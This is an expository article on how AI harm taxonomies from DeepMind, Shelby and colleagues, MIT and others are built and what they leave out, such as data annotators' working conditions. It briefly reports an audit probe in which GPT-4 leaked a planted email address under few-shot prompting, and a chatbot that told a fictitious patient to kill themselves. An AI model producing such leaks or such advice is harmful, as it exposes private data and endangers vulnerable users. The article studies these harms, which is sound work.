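# Expert-built taxonomies of harm from language models: how they are made and what they leave out

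## What a harm taxonomy is and which ones are in use

A harm taxonomy is an ordered set of named categories for the harms, or risks of harm, of a technology. Since 2021, researchers at AI companies and universities have published many such lists for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Developers, auditors and regulators use these lists to decide what to look for. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) covers 74 documents that classify the risks of AI, all but five published after 2020.

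*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) presents a taxonomy, drawn up at the AI company DeepMind, of 21 risks in six areas. It includes some subtle harms, such as a model assuming that everyone called Max is a man. It leaves out the working conditions of data annotators, the people who label examples for a model to learn from, because the team chose to cover the risks of operating a language model and not those of training one. Researchers had already raised concerns about these conditions, and the paper cites those concerns.

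A harm is an adverse effect that a person, a group, a society or the environment suffers. A risk is the possibility of harm. A claim of harm needs evidence that someone or something suffered it, while a claim of risk may rest on an argument about what a model could do. Writers in the field use both words loosely. Weidinger and colleagues call their main chapter a classification of harms but list risks in it, though they mark each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", which preserves most of the distinction.

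An effect is sociotechnical if it arises from a technical system together with people, institutions and power. For example, a model that handles one language badly gets a poor test score in a laboratory. If a welfare office starts to answer enquiries through the model, speakers of that language may miss payments, and how many do will depend on whether the office has kept any clerks. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) builds this into its definition of harms as adverse lived experiences "resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". Read strictly, that definition begins at deployment, so it would exclude harm to an annotator who did her work before the release.

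### Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm

Representational harm is harm done by how a system portrays, labels or ignores a social group. Shelby and colleagues give the example of a language model that refers to women doctors as if the word "doctor" excluded women. This counts as harm even if nobody loses a job or a payment.

Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds resources or opportunities from a group. If an employer has a language model rank job applicants, and the model puts men's CVs above equally good ones from women, the women lose interviews. In the language-model example that Shelby and colleagues give, a model produces work that exploits artists' ideas without quite breaching copyright, and the artists' income falls. This example fits the definition a little awkwardly, since no system has withheld anything from the artists, and it shows how broadly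 a heading can be applied.

Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. If a chatbot answers well in English but makes elementary mistakes in another language, speakers of that language waste time, and a mistake about medicine could also harm their health. The DeepMind list of 21 risks includes lower performance for some languages and social groups.

The terms "allocative" and "representational" come from 2017 work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, which *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) credits with dividing the consequences of machine learning into these two kinds. Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, presented the terms that year in her keynote "The Trouble with Bias" at Neural Information Processing Systems, a large annual machine-learning conference. According to Gizmodo, she began with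 the problem that "bias" had a precise mathematical meaning for her audience, usually an error in estimation or a sample that over- or under-represents a population, and that they had talked less about what a system does to different groups of people. Shelby and colleagues attribute the term "quality-of-service harm" to Bird and colleagues.

The three terms overlap. Shelby and colleagues list alienation, the feeling of not belonging, as a sub-type of both representational harm and quality-of-service harm.

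### The main taxonomies and their users

Besides the lists from DeepMind, Shelby's team and MIT, two others matter because they started from unusual sources. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) is based on reported incidents. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) draws on government regulations and company policies.

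| Taxonomy | Maker | Year | Source material | Number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | DeepMind, with university co-authors | 2021, with later versions to 2023 | Research from several fields, civil-society analyses, news reports, the team's own expertise | 6 areas, 21 risks (2021 version) |
| Shelby and colleagues | Google, McGill University, Australian National University | 2023 | 172 articles and frameworks, mostly computing research | 5 types, with sub-types |
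| Abercrombie and colleagues | Volunteer working group around the AIAAIC Repository | 2024 | More than 1,500 incidents and issues, plus older taxonomies | 9 categories, 69 sub-categories |
| *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* | Virtue AI, Stanford University and others | 2024 | 8 government and 16 company policies | 4 levels, of 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories |
| Slattery and colleagues | MIT FutureTech and others | 2026 version | 74 existing documents, with 1,725 risks | 7 domains, with subdomains |

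Most of these taxonomies are written for specialists. Abercrombie and colleagues compare 14 earlier taxonomies and classify seven as aimed at "the AI community", six at developers, industry or policy makers, and one at the public. They were proposing their own taxonomy for the public, which could have influenced their count, but Shelby and colleagues did write theirs for practitioners who know little about harms.

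Developers can use a taxonomy to choose their tests and to organise model documentation, the published account of what a model does and how its makers checked it. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) is a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, and takes its 314 categories from the AIR 2024 taxonomy. A developer who relies on this benchmark has no result to report for a harm outside those categories. Slattery and colleagues argue that, with dozens of partly overlapping lists in circulation, developers may publish safety plans that address relatively few risks, and outside evaluators may not notice.

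The same team worries that terms are ambiguous, a problem that matters most to regulators. "Privacy" may mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data, or that people are free from government surveillance, and a rule against such leaks would not limit surveillance. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council has called shared terms and taxonomies essential for managing risk across jurisdictions.

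*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), written for the audit firm Eticas, shows how an audit turns one taxonomy entry, the leaking of personal data, into a grade. The paper matches this entry to others in seven outside frameworks, including AIR 2024 and the MIT repository, so that one test can supply evidence under all seven. The tester places an email address in the text the model is working with and counts how often the model discloses it. An early version of GPT-4 disclosed the address 0% of the time when the prompt contained no examples of such a disclosure, 51% with one example and 84% with three. The firm's method converts each rate into a severity score and uses the worst of the three, which gives a grade of E, the lowest. Averaging the rates would have given 45% and hidden how sharply disclosure rose with only a few examples.

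The model is years old, and the figures come from a public benchmark, not from an audit of a client's system, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out. The taxonomy entry also names a further route for the leak, from one customer of a shared system to another, for which the firm has no test yet. So a taxonomy can describe a harm precisely while nobody is checking for it. In the firm's view, almost all existing taxonomies list harms without providing tests for them. The firm sells such testing, which is a reason for some caution about the "almost all", but its worked example makes the difference between a catalogue and a test hard to dispute.

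Incident coders start with a reported case and look for the category it belongs in. Abercrombie and colleagues did this with entries from the AIAAIC Repository, a public record of incidents involving AI and algorithms, and used the cases on which coders disagreed to revise their definitions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, has its own framework, which separates tangible from intangible harms and realised from potential ones. The AI Incident Database, another public collection, appears to use a customised version of it. A case that fits no category will be hard to find again in any of these records, even if journalists reported it well.

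### Why a classification steers attention

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), the classic treatment of this problem, describes a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things in order to do some kind of work. In an ideal system, the boxes follow consistent principles, no item fits two of them, and every item fits somewhere. Bowker and Star had never seen a working system that met these requirements, and doubted that one could. AI taxonomies don't meet them either. Alienation appears in two of the categories above, and Slattery and colleagues put 21% of risks under "Other" when they sorted them by whether a human or an AI system caused them.

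Much of the book concerns the International Classification of Diseases, which governments and hospitals use to record illness and causes of death. The original version had about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the census sheets then in use. Some causes of death lost their place over time. British records for 1650 list 31 deaths by wolves, while the 1948 edition has separate categories only for dogs and rats among nonvenomous animals that kill people. Spirit possession is harder to classify because some cultures accept it as a cause of death, while the international form follows Western medicine. The World Health Organization found a way to include such deaths in the statistics, under the heading "non-existent disease".

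The categories in a taxonomy affect what gets attention because money, research and staff are assigned by category. Before a group at the University of Iowa drew up a list of 336 nursing interventions, much of what nurses did had no place in the medical record. One nurse told Bowker and Star that "we were just thrown in with the cost of the room". With a list, hospitals could compare nursing work, cost it and study its results. The list's makers were well aware of the danger that hospitals could also use it to watch nurses more closely and give some of their tasks to cheaper staff. A group may therefore have reasons to stay off a list.

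The effect can also reinforce itself. Suppose that doctors classify all diseases by physical signs. Their forms have room only for physical signs, so they record nothing else and offer only physical treatments. After some years, the records seem to show that disease is purely physical. Bowker and Star call this convergence. The same could happen with language models if researchers test for the harms on a list and publish the results, and someone then compiles the next list from that literature. The analogy with medicine doesn't establish that this happens, which would require evidence.

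Bowker and Star write that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another", but that this is inescapable and not inherently bad. A complete list would be too long to use. A 1927 manual of joint causes of death had about 8,300 terms, and a full guide to their possible combinations would have filled 61 volumes of a thousand pages each. Shelby and colleagues accept that their own taxonomy leaves things out, and warn that a taxonomy can hinder its users' imagination and draw their attention away from other harms.

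### Four ways to leave a harm out

If every taxonomy leaves something out, pointing to an omission is a weak criticism of any one of them. A critic has to show how the harm came to be left out, because different kinds of omission require different evidence and different fixes.

A *declared exclusion* is a harm that the makers of a taxonomy say they left out of scope, as Weidinger and colleagues did with annotators' working conditions. Because the scope statement names the exclusion, reports of badly treated annotators would not show that the team had overlooked the problem. People can still dispute whether the exclusion was sensible and whether later users of the taxonomy know about it. Widening the scope or adding a companion list would cover the excluded harm.

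A *missing category* is a harm within scope for which the taxonomy has no heading. For example, a general list of AI risks might have no entry for harms that arise when several AI systems interact. Slattery and colleagues found such multi-agent risks in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed, though some of the others dealt with narrower subjects, so leaving these risks out was not necessarily a gap. To show that a category is missing, a critic needs an actual case, or at least a well-founded account of how one could arise, and must check that it fits under none of the existing headings. The taxonomy's makers can then add a heading for it.

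That method doesn't work for an *over-broad category*, because a defender can always reply that the heading covers the harm, even if its wording is too general for anyone to recognise the harm or test for it. In the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed, one such category was "Damage to political and economic institutions", which their coders found too broad to classify by cause. A better way to show that a category is too broad is to give several people the same cases and see whether they classify them alike, or to ask a tester to write a test for the category. To fix such a category, its makers have to divide it and supply examples.

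A *misframed category* is the hardest to see from outside. Its heading covers the harm but describes it from the developer's or expert's position and omits what matters to the people harmed. "Non-existent disease" is a clear example from medicine. Suppose an automatic filter marks a disabled woman's post about her own life as toxic. Shelby and colleagues cite research in which such filters were more likely to do this to text that mentions disability. The developer files the event under "classifier error", which is accurate but leaves out that software has labelled her life unfit for others to read about. Counting incidents will not expose the problem, since the developer has already counted this one. Exposing it requires asking the people affected and comparing their account with the wording of the heading. The heading then needs to be rewritten, preferably with their participation.

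Taxonomies can miss the same harm in different ways. The MIT repository has a subdomain on inequality and the quality of employment, and its short description includes "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers". An annotator's complaint would fit there, but the description doesn't mention people who label data, so an auditor could easily overlook them. If critics object that annotators are missing, DeepMind's team can point to its scope statement, but the MIT team would have to show that auditors who use the subdomain do think of annotators.

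## Setting the scope: DeepMind's taxonomy and its stated exclusions

Anyone who draws up a harm taxonomy must first decide what to look at. For DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy, 23 people from several disciplines made that decision. All of them worked at the company, and three also had university affiliations. They started in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

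Weidinger and colleagues gathered possible risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender, linguistics, and technology in society, along with civil-society analyses and news reports. They then added risks from "our own experience and expertise". The list could therefore include only harms that at least one of the 23 researchers had come across at work or in their reading.

For each risk they wrote a short invented exchange with a model. The leaking of personal details from training data carries the label "observed", because Lee Luda, a chatbot from the company ScatterLab, had disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers. A model that correctly guesses private facts its training data never contained counts as anticipated. For each of the six areas, the team described how harm comes about:

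- Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity (4 risks): the model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training data.
- Information hazards (3): the model reveals true information that is private or dangerous.
- Misinformation harms (3): the model treats false or poor information as probable.
- Malicious uses (4): people use the model to do harm on purpose, for example to commit fraud.
- Human-computer interaction harms (3): people converse with a chatbot and trust it too far, or the product's design repeats a stereotype.
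- Automation, access and environmental harms (4): widely used applications benefit some groups more than others, and running them uses energy.

### Exclusionary norms

Exclusionary norms, one of the four discrimination risks, concern language that treats some people as if they did not exist. In the team's invented example, a user asks what a family is, and the model answers that it is a man and a woman who get married and have children. This definition leaves out a single parent's household, even though it contains no insult.

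The team suggests a technical cause. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and many systems then pick the likeliest word every time. If 70% of the sentences about families in the training text describe a married man and woman, a system that always picks the likeliest continuation may describe the married couple 100% of the time, exaggerating the norm. Outdated norms may also persist. A model trained on older text will keep calling doctors "he", people may copy its usage, and their writing may end up in the training data of later models.

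This risk differs from that of a system working less well for a minority. The team's example is face-recognition software that sorts everyone into men and women. Making the software more accurate would not help a non-binary person, because it has no category for them. The remedy is not always obvious, because guessing that someone called Ludwig is a man is usually right and sometimes useful.

The 2021 report labels this risk "observed", which seems generous. Most of its evidence comes from neighbouring technologies, such as face recognition and an image-cropping tool. Its evidence from a large language model is that GPT-3 tended to answer with common words when the correct answer was something rarer. That is a real fault, but linking it to the denial of someone's identity takes a further argument. Scholars of gender and language had already worked out that argument, which is a good reason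 to consult them when listing harms that no one has yet measured well.

### What the team left out, and who bears it

The largest stated exclusion is the training stage, including annotators' working conditions, the hardware's supply chains and most of the environmental impact. The team gives no reason beyond its focus on the models' operation, and it refers readers to other work on each topic, such as Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's on "ghost workers" and Kate Crawford's on supply chains.

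The annotators bear the first of these harms. For the hardware, *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) points to the mining of rare metals, which can injure miners and break up communities, mostly in the global south. Everyone bears some of the environmental harm, but pollution and displacement fall hardest on people who are already marginalised.

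The team did not apply this limit strictly. One heading in the taxonomy is "Environmental harms from operating LMs", yet the report's summary also mentions the environmental cost of training. If the report could mention training energy under a heading about operation, its scope could presumably have included the annotators too.

The team also left out risks that depend on a specific application, such as those to patients who use a therapy chatbot. The 2021 report's scope statement gives no reason for this, although the report notes elsewhere that affected communities are hard to identify before anyone has decided what a model is for. Some of these harms can still fit under a general heading. Under misinformation, a later version of the list cites a test in which medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered "I think you should".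 That heading covers bad advice, but it would not cover the isolation and dependence that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe as risks for people who turn to chatbots for mental-health support.

The taxonomy also excluded superintelligence and capabilities "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art." No one had yet suffered harm from these, though the worst cases would affect everyone. The team left them out because they were far off and because existential risk had a separate literature.

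Finally, the team excluded systems that combine language with images or robotics, because these "require distinct risk assessments". This leaves out people whose faces appear in faked pictures. The team's later work shows that this reason has held up best of those it gave.

### The versions of 2022 and 2023

*Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) is a conference version by the same 23 people. It still has 21 risks in six areas, some of them renamed, and it treats anticipated risks separately and more briefly. It also describes the method in more detail. The team held horizon-scanning workshops, where DeepMind researchers tried to foresee problems, and then reviewed the literature to "ensure that there were no gaps in coverage".

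All the exclusions remain, though harms from training are now called "upstream" risks and the rule about applications has one exception, for general conversational agents. A literature review can't fix omissions of this kind, because reviewers looking for harms from operating a model will leave out a study of annotators even when they find it. Even so, the team now calls its taxonomy "comprehensive" rather than "initial".

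A year later, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed three layers for sorting tests, alongside a separate taxonomy of harms. For misinformation, testers at the capability layer measure how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe these statements, which may depend on how clearly the product labels synthetic content. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on public trust, which depend partly on whether a society has working fact-checkers. A model could do badly at the first layer but deceive few people, or do fairly well and still deceive many because millions use it.

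The taxonomy that accompanies the layers still has six areas, but it drops several of the old exclusions. It includes exploitative labour practices in building AI systems, such as the real-world case of annotators exposed to toxic audiovisual material, and environmental damage from both developing and using models. It also covers images, audio and video. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless under a photograph of a skunk but may be harassment under a photograph of a group of people. A tester who checked the caption and the photograph separately would find nothing wrong with either, so the team had been right that multimodal systems need their own assessment.

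The taxonomy still has no heading for hardware supply chains, and few evaluations covered its new heading for annotators. The team collected all the evaluations of generative AI it knew of and found 83 for representation harms. Socioeconomic and environmental harms, the area that includes annotators, had among the fewest.

### Wider scopes

Other teams started with a broader scope. For *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), Solaiman, Talat and colleagues held workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, then invited thirty more researchers to build on the result. The paper lists seven kinds of impact that evaluators can examine in a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen a use for it. One of the seven is the labour of labelling data and moderating content. Five more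 categories cover effects on people and society, such as the concentration of authority.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed 167 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other products on. They sorted the harms into 14 categories and asked whether each one affects individuals, society or the biosphere.

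Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Harms*, screened 1,986 records, kept 200 and interviewed ten safety engineers and policy makers. They arranged harms roughly by stage of the model's lifecycle, starting with those that occur before deployment.

| Harm | DeepMind's lists, 2021 and 2022 | Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | Solaiman and colleagues | Domínguez Hernández and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
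|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data workers' conditions | Excluded | Has a heading | Has a heading | No heading | Has a heading |
| Hardware supply chains | Excluded | No heading | Under environmental costs | Under biospheric harms | Under environmental harms |
| Environmental cost of training | Mostly excluded | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Images, audio and video | Excluded | Included | Included | Included | Excluded |

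The comparison with Solaiman and colleagues is the most damaging to DeepMind's choice to leave out data annotators, because it shows that studying a model apart from its uses does not require this. In 2022 the DeepMind team said it was studying "raw" language models, without a specific application. This is close to what Solaiman and colleagues mean by a base system, and they included the people who label the data.

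Even a taxonomy with a wide scope can make a group hard to find. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues mention the unjust extraction of labour in their opening summary and discuss the miners, but data workers don't appear in any of their 14 headings. An auditor would probably have to look for them under "systemic social and economic risks and harms", which could cover almost anything. Chen and colleagues do have a heading for labour, but it groups the exploitation of annotators with researchers' working conditions and the concentration of academic resources. A university that can't afford computing power has little in common with a worker who spends her day reading threats, and a remedy for one won't help the other.

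Solaiman and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, which starts with checking whether a company follows published standards for fair crowdwork, the piecemeal online labour through which people do much of this work. The company should also record who the workers are, what instructions they received and how it paid them. Where the material is traumatic, evaluators can ask about breaks, psychological support and limits on how much of it a worker sees in one session.

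These lists are also limited in scope. Solaiman and colleagues leave out robots, autonomous vehicles and drone warfare, and Chen and colleagues leave out small models and those that handle images.

### What the exclusion costs data workers

Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 450,000 annotators and raters worldwide, with median earnings of $2.10 an hour. They also cite wage data in which the price of an annotation task fell by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and psychologists' accounts of symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress among people who label graphic or hateful text. All of this is second-hand, so the numbers need checking against the original studies.

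Solaiman and colleagues explain why better numbers are hard to get. Companies outsource the work, few rules require them to document it, and workers with precarious contracts may not be able to document bad conditions themselves. We can therefore infer little about how common the harm is from the shortage of published evidence. A team that builds its list from that evidence will tend to underrate the harm, even if conditions aren't bad everywhere.

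The distinction between training and operation also fits crowdworkers badly. According to Solaiman and colleagues, they label data before training, rate a model during development, and moderate or correct its output after release. A worker who checks a running chatbot's answers is helping to operate it, so harm to her was not clearly within DeepMind's declared exclusion. Yet the nearest heading on the 2021 list concerns inequality and job quality in general. The problem in her case is an over-broad category, even if harm to a colleague who labelled data before the release falls under the exclusion.

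Leaving harm to annotators off DeepMind's list also affects decisions about safety. The list includes toxic language as a harm to users, and one way to reduce it is to have more workers read and label hateful text so that models learn to refuse to produce it. Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2021 that a measure against one risk may aggravate another, as when filtering toxic speech makes a model work less well for some social groups. A developer using the list can see that trade-off because both harms have headings. The list doesn't show the trade-off between users and annotators because it has no heading for harm to annotators.

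Testing raises the same difficulty. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues noted that human judgement is the standard of truth for most areas of risk, and that the people who provide it often have precarious jobs and may be harmed by the work. The researchers proposed studying this through surveys and interviews at the human interaction layer.

There is little evidence that DeepMind left out harms that arise in training because it buys annotation and hardware itself. The team cited the scholars who had raised these concerns, and within two years it had added most of the harms to its own list.

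### The opposite complaint

Someone who worries chiefly about much more capable AI could object that DeepMind's list was too narrow because it excluded risks that are "several years in the future". That exclusion becomes outdated as time passes, so anyone using the 2021 version today would have to reconsider which risks still belong in that group.

By 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had written that research on present harms and research on "extreme" risks were converging, as their timescales and underlying technology became more alike. Their taxonomy includes helping to create a new biohazard and writing code to break into government systems, both marked as hypothetical at the time.

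Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that governments have given too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms that people already suffer. In their review, 42.5% of the papers deal with bias and societal prejudices at the individual level, while only 1.2% deal with extreme or catastrophic risks. These figures describe the literature they sampled, but they are weak evidence about the size of the danger. The review started from a core set of papers on algorithmic harms, its search ended in 2023, and academics can't publish case studies of a catastrophe that has not happened. Both complaints are about priorities, and counting papers won't settle which harms deserve the most attention.

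### How good is the authors' defence?

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues called their taxonomy "merely a starting point", gave the dates of the work and said that it would need updating. They also wrote that responsible innovation requires dialogue with affected communities, and that they hoped to work with them. This is a strong defence of the first version, because any team has to stop somewhere, and this one said where it stopped and told readers where to find the rest.

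The defence is weaker for the 2022 paper. By then the team had had time to consult people outside the company, but it describes using only workshops among its own researchers and a literature review. "Comprehensive" is also an awkward word for a list with four declared exclusions, even though the scope statement still appears early in the paper.

Readers can easily miss the report's stated exclusions. The 2021 report opens with a guide to reading it in one minute or ten. The one-minute reading covers the table of risks, and the ten-minute reading adds the abstract and the bold text in the main chapter. Neither includes the page on limitations, and the abstract doesn't mention the exclusions.

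The exclusions can also get lost when other researchers borrow the list, as the MIT team did when it used DeepMind's taxonomy as a starting point for its own. Chen and colleagues credit Weidinger's work as one of their sources and summarise its areas of risk in one sentence, without mentioning its exclusions. The summary also omits misinformation, one of the six areas. The missing caveat did little damage in this case, because Chen and colleagues looked for pre-deployment harms themselves. A team that thought the six areas covered everything would not have been prompted to look for them.

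DeepMind can't control how others use its taxonomy, and it would be unfair to blame it for every careless use. But it could easily have made careless use less likely by adding a line to the table of risks that names the harms outside the taxonomy's scope. Later users share the responsibility, since anyone who adopts the list for an audit can read the scope statement and decide whether its boundary suits the audit.

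## Building categories from published research: the Shelby taxonomy

DeepMind's team built its list partly from its members' own knowledge. Shelby and colleagues studied how computing researchers conceptualise harms from algorithmic systems through a scoping review, a structured search that maps what a field has said on a subject. They documented the search, so an outsider can trace how a harm got onto their list or was dropped. Such a review can find only harms that somebody has written about, however carefully a team runs it.

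### The search

The team began in February 2022 by searching the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a large index of computing research, for eight terms. Five were "harm" preceded by "AI", "ML" (machine learning), "data", "algorithmic" or "sociotechnical". Two more were the established names "representational harm" and "allocative harm", and the last was for taxonomies of harm. The search returned 118 papers, and 85 remained after the team removed duplicates.

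All eight terms contain the word "harm", so the search would miss a sociology paper that says scheduling software exhausts hospital cleaners but uses none of these phrases. The team expected this problem and followed the citations in the papers it had found, which led to sociology and to reports from non-governmental organisations. It also searched the output of professional bodies and drew on its members' own knowledge and contacts. These routes added 125 sources, more than the database had supplied. The team then excluded 38 sources that did not fit its criteria or could not be obtained in full, leaving 172.

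Following citations is a good way to find work that uses different words, but it leads mostly to what the first papers' authors had already read. It will miss a tenants' union's report on screening software that no academic has cited. Someone on the team might still know of the report, but then its inclusion depends on who is on the team, much as inclusion did at DeepMind.

### From 169 codes to 20 sub-types

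Two researchers independently recorded how each source defined or described harm. They gave each new kind of harm a short label, called a code, and noted each time it came up again. The team stopped looking for more sources when it reached theoretical saturation, the point at which further reading produces no new themes. This rule is sensible, but it applies only to the kinds of sources already read. For example, a team could find nothing new in the last twenty of two hundred computing papers and still miss harms described in court filings.

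The researchers then merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped others by the setting where the harm occurred. For example, they put online stalking and the sharing of explicit images without consent in a cluster about hate, harassment and violence. They repeated the clustering three times, refining the wording and examples. They wanted few enough categories for a newcomer to manage, and ended with five types and 20 sub-types.

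| Harm type | Initial codes | Final sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | 14 | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and alienating social groups; denying people the opportunity to self-identify; reifying essentialist social categories |
| Allocative | 11 | Opportunity loss; economic loss |
| Quality-of-service | 10 | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit |
| Interpersonal | 66 | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations |
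| Societal | 68 | Information harms; cultural harms; political and civic harms; macro socio-economic harms; environmental harms |

Interpersonal harms occur when a system damages relationships between people, or a person's sense of self and control. In one of the team's examples, a woman had left a controlling partner. When her car's air conditioning later went off as she drove, she learned that a second person was using the car's app. Societal harms are large-scale effects that people often feel only indirectly, such as the spread of false information.

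Researchers had already settled on the names representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm, and the team adopted them. These three types account for only 35 of the 169 codes. The other 134 belong to two types that the team formed during the clustering, where each sub-type contains about 15 codes on average, compared with two or three for a representational sub-type. Codes vary in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the taxonomy is most detailed where researchers had already agreed on their terms and coarsest where they had described the greatest variety of harms.

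"Macro socio-economic harms" is one of the coarse sub-types, covering digital divides, unemployment, deskilling and exploited labour, including harm in AI's supply chains. It therefore includes harm to annotators, even though the team's definition of harm begins with a system's deployment. A practitioner who knows little about harms would probably not think to look there for harm to annotators.

The team finished recording harms in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Only two of the 20 examples that illustrate the sub-types are about language models, and both come from DeepMind's 2022 list. Most of the others are about technologies such as search engines, advertising, speech recognition and image classifiers. Anyone who applies the taxonomy to a chatbot has to work out what a sub-type such as "increased labour" would look like there.

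### How a harm loses its name

To name a category, Shelby and colleagues looked for a dominant term in the cluster, based on how often the literature cited it. They used that term if it was also broad enough to cover the different harms in the cluster.

An invented example shows how this rule could lose a harm. Ten papers discuss chatbots that companies train on the messages of people who have died. Nine call the harm "posthumous privacy violation". In the tenth, widows say in interviews that the chatbot's messages stop them from getting used to their husbands' deaths, which the author calls "interrupted mourning". The coders put all ten papers in one cluster because they concern the same technology. Working quickly, they might think the dominant term, "posthumous privacy violation", is broad enough to cover the tenth paper. If they make it the heading, "interrupted mourning" disappears from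 the list.

An auditor who works from that heading will check whether the dead person or the heirs agreed to the use of the messages. If a widow signed the consent form herself, the auditor will find no violation, and nothing on the list would lead anyone to ask how she is coping. The taxonomy is missing a category, although one heading seems to cover all ten papers.

The nine papers may not even be independent. If one laboratory coined the term and eight other teams picked it up, the count measures how widely the term has spread among researchers and is weak evidence of how many people suffer the harm, or how badly.

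Naming by frequency has advantages. People who use the same word can find each other's work, and many rare terms are probably synonyms. Coders can also keep a rare harm by making it a sub-type or describing it under the heading. Where they could, Shelby and colleagues prioritised marginalised people's own descriptions of harms, and many of their examples quote those people directly. One woman planning a lesbian wedding, for example, said she was sick of searching for ideas and seeing straight ones. If the widows' account were kept in this way, an auditor who read the full description would at least come across it.

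### Six sub-types from image tagging

For representational harm, the team adopted the sub-types from a 2021 workshop paper on image tagging, in which software attaches words to pictures, rather than relying on frequency. It judged that its 14 codes were analogous to these sub-types, and it kept their wording so that researchers would use consistent terms. This is a slightly odd choice, since Shelby and colleagues observe that domain-specific taxonomies are hard to apply to a wide range of systems. They broadened the definitions to address this. For example, erasing a group had meant failing to tag its members or things associated with its identity, but in the new taxonomy it means that the group is systematically absent or under-represented.

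A later version of the image-tagging work, by Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, describes four types:

- **Reifying** means treating social groups as fixed and natural. Developers do this when they build a classifier on the assumption that there are two genders and that a photograph shows which one a person has.
- **Stereotyping** occurs when a system applies the tag "nurse" to pictures of female doctors.
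- **Demeaning** occurs when it tags a religious group's wedding clothes as "costume".
- **Erasing** occurs when it has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah.

Keeping these harms separate matters in practice because fixing one can cause another. The obvious way to stop a tagger from reifying social groups is to remove the tags that name them, but preventing erasure would usually mean keeping those tags and applying them correctly. A developer whose list had only the heading "representational harm" could fix one problem, create the other and report an improvement. Katzman and colleagues give the example of the blogging platform Tumblr, whose ban on adult content also removed posts from queer communities.

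Test results may not reveal the trade-off. Katzman and colleagues sorted the existing tests into five kinds, such as comparing a system's accuracy across groups or changing one detail of a picture to see whether the tags change. They found that each kind could measure all four harms. A tester therefore has to state which harm a test is meant to measure, which requires a separate name for each harm.

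The 2021 workshop paper also had a sub-type called alienating, in which a system doesn't acknowledge that someone's group membership matters to what a picture shows. Shelby and colleagues kept it, although they found no other work in their corpus that described it. Meanwhile, the image-tagging taxonomy changed. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) lists five types, and alienating is no longer one of them. The 2023 version puts this kind of failure under erasing, giving the example of a system that tags a march of women suffragists as "people", "walking" and "street". It also treats denying people the ability to self-identify as a harm to individuals, separate from the four types, because representational harms concern the standing of whole groups. These changes soon ended the consistency that had justified borrowing the list.

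Only one source described alienating, but it got its own heading because it was part of an established taxonomy. Two of that taxonomy's creators, Solon Barocas and Hanna Wallach, had helped introduce the term "representational harm" in 2017. A team that wanted consistent terms would have much less reason to keep an equally rare term from a trade union's report.

### Two headings for lost resources

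The team reduced its 11 allocative codes to economic loss and opportunity loss. Economic loss is about money, as when a video platform stops paying some creators or a pricing algorithm charges some customers more. Opportunity loss covers almost everything else an institution can withhold. Shelby and colleagues quote an example of systems that wrongly deny people of colour "welfare benefits, kidney transplants, and mortgages".

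The sub-type "opportunity loss" is too broad to help a tester decide how serious a failure would be. It covers someone who is refused a mortgage and can often try another bank, as well as someone who is refused a kidney and may die. It also includes tools that look for children at risk of maltreatment and can amplify existing bias against poor parents. A parent whom such a tool wrongly flags may face an investigation, and "opportunity loss" arguably misdescribes that harm.

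Shelby and colleagues expect harms to overlap and advise users to consider several types at once. A careful auditor would therefore also check the sub-types on health and on loss of control, though one in a hurry may stop at the first heading that seems to fit.

### What the team concedes

Shelby and colleagues say that the literature aligns mainly with Eurocentric worldviews, that their sources were in English, and that they did not survey advocacy by communities. They accept that people may describe harms differently from the scholars who study them, and that many harms may never have appeared in scholarship. They also warn that their list could narrow users' imagination. They write that it would be a mistake to regard their taxonomy as final or comprehensive, whereas DeepMind's team called its own 2022 taxonomy "comprehensive".

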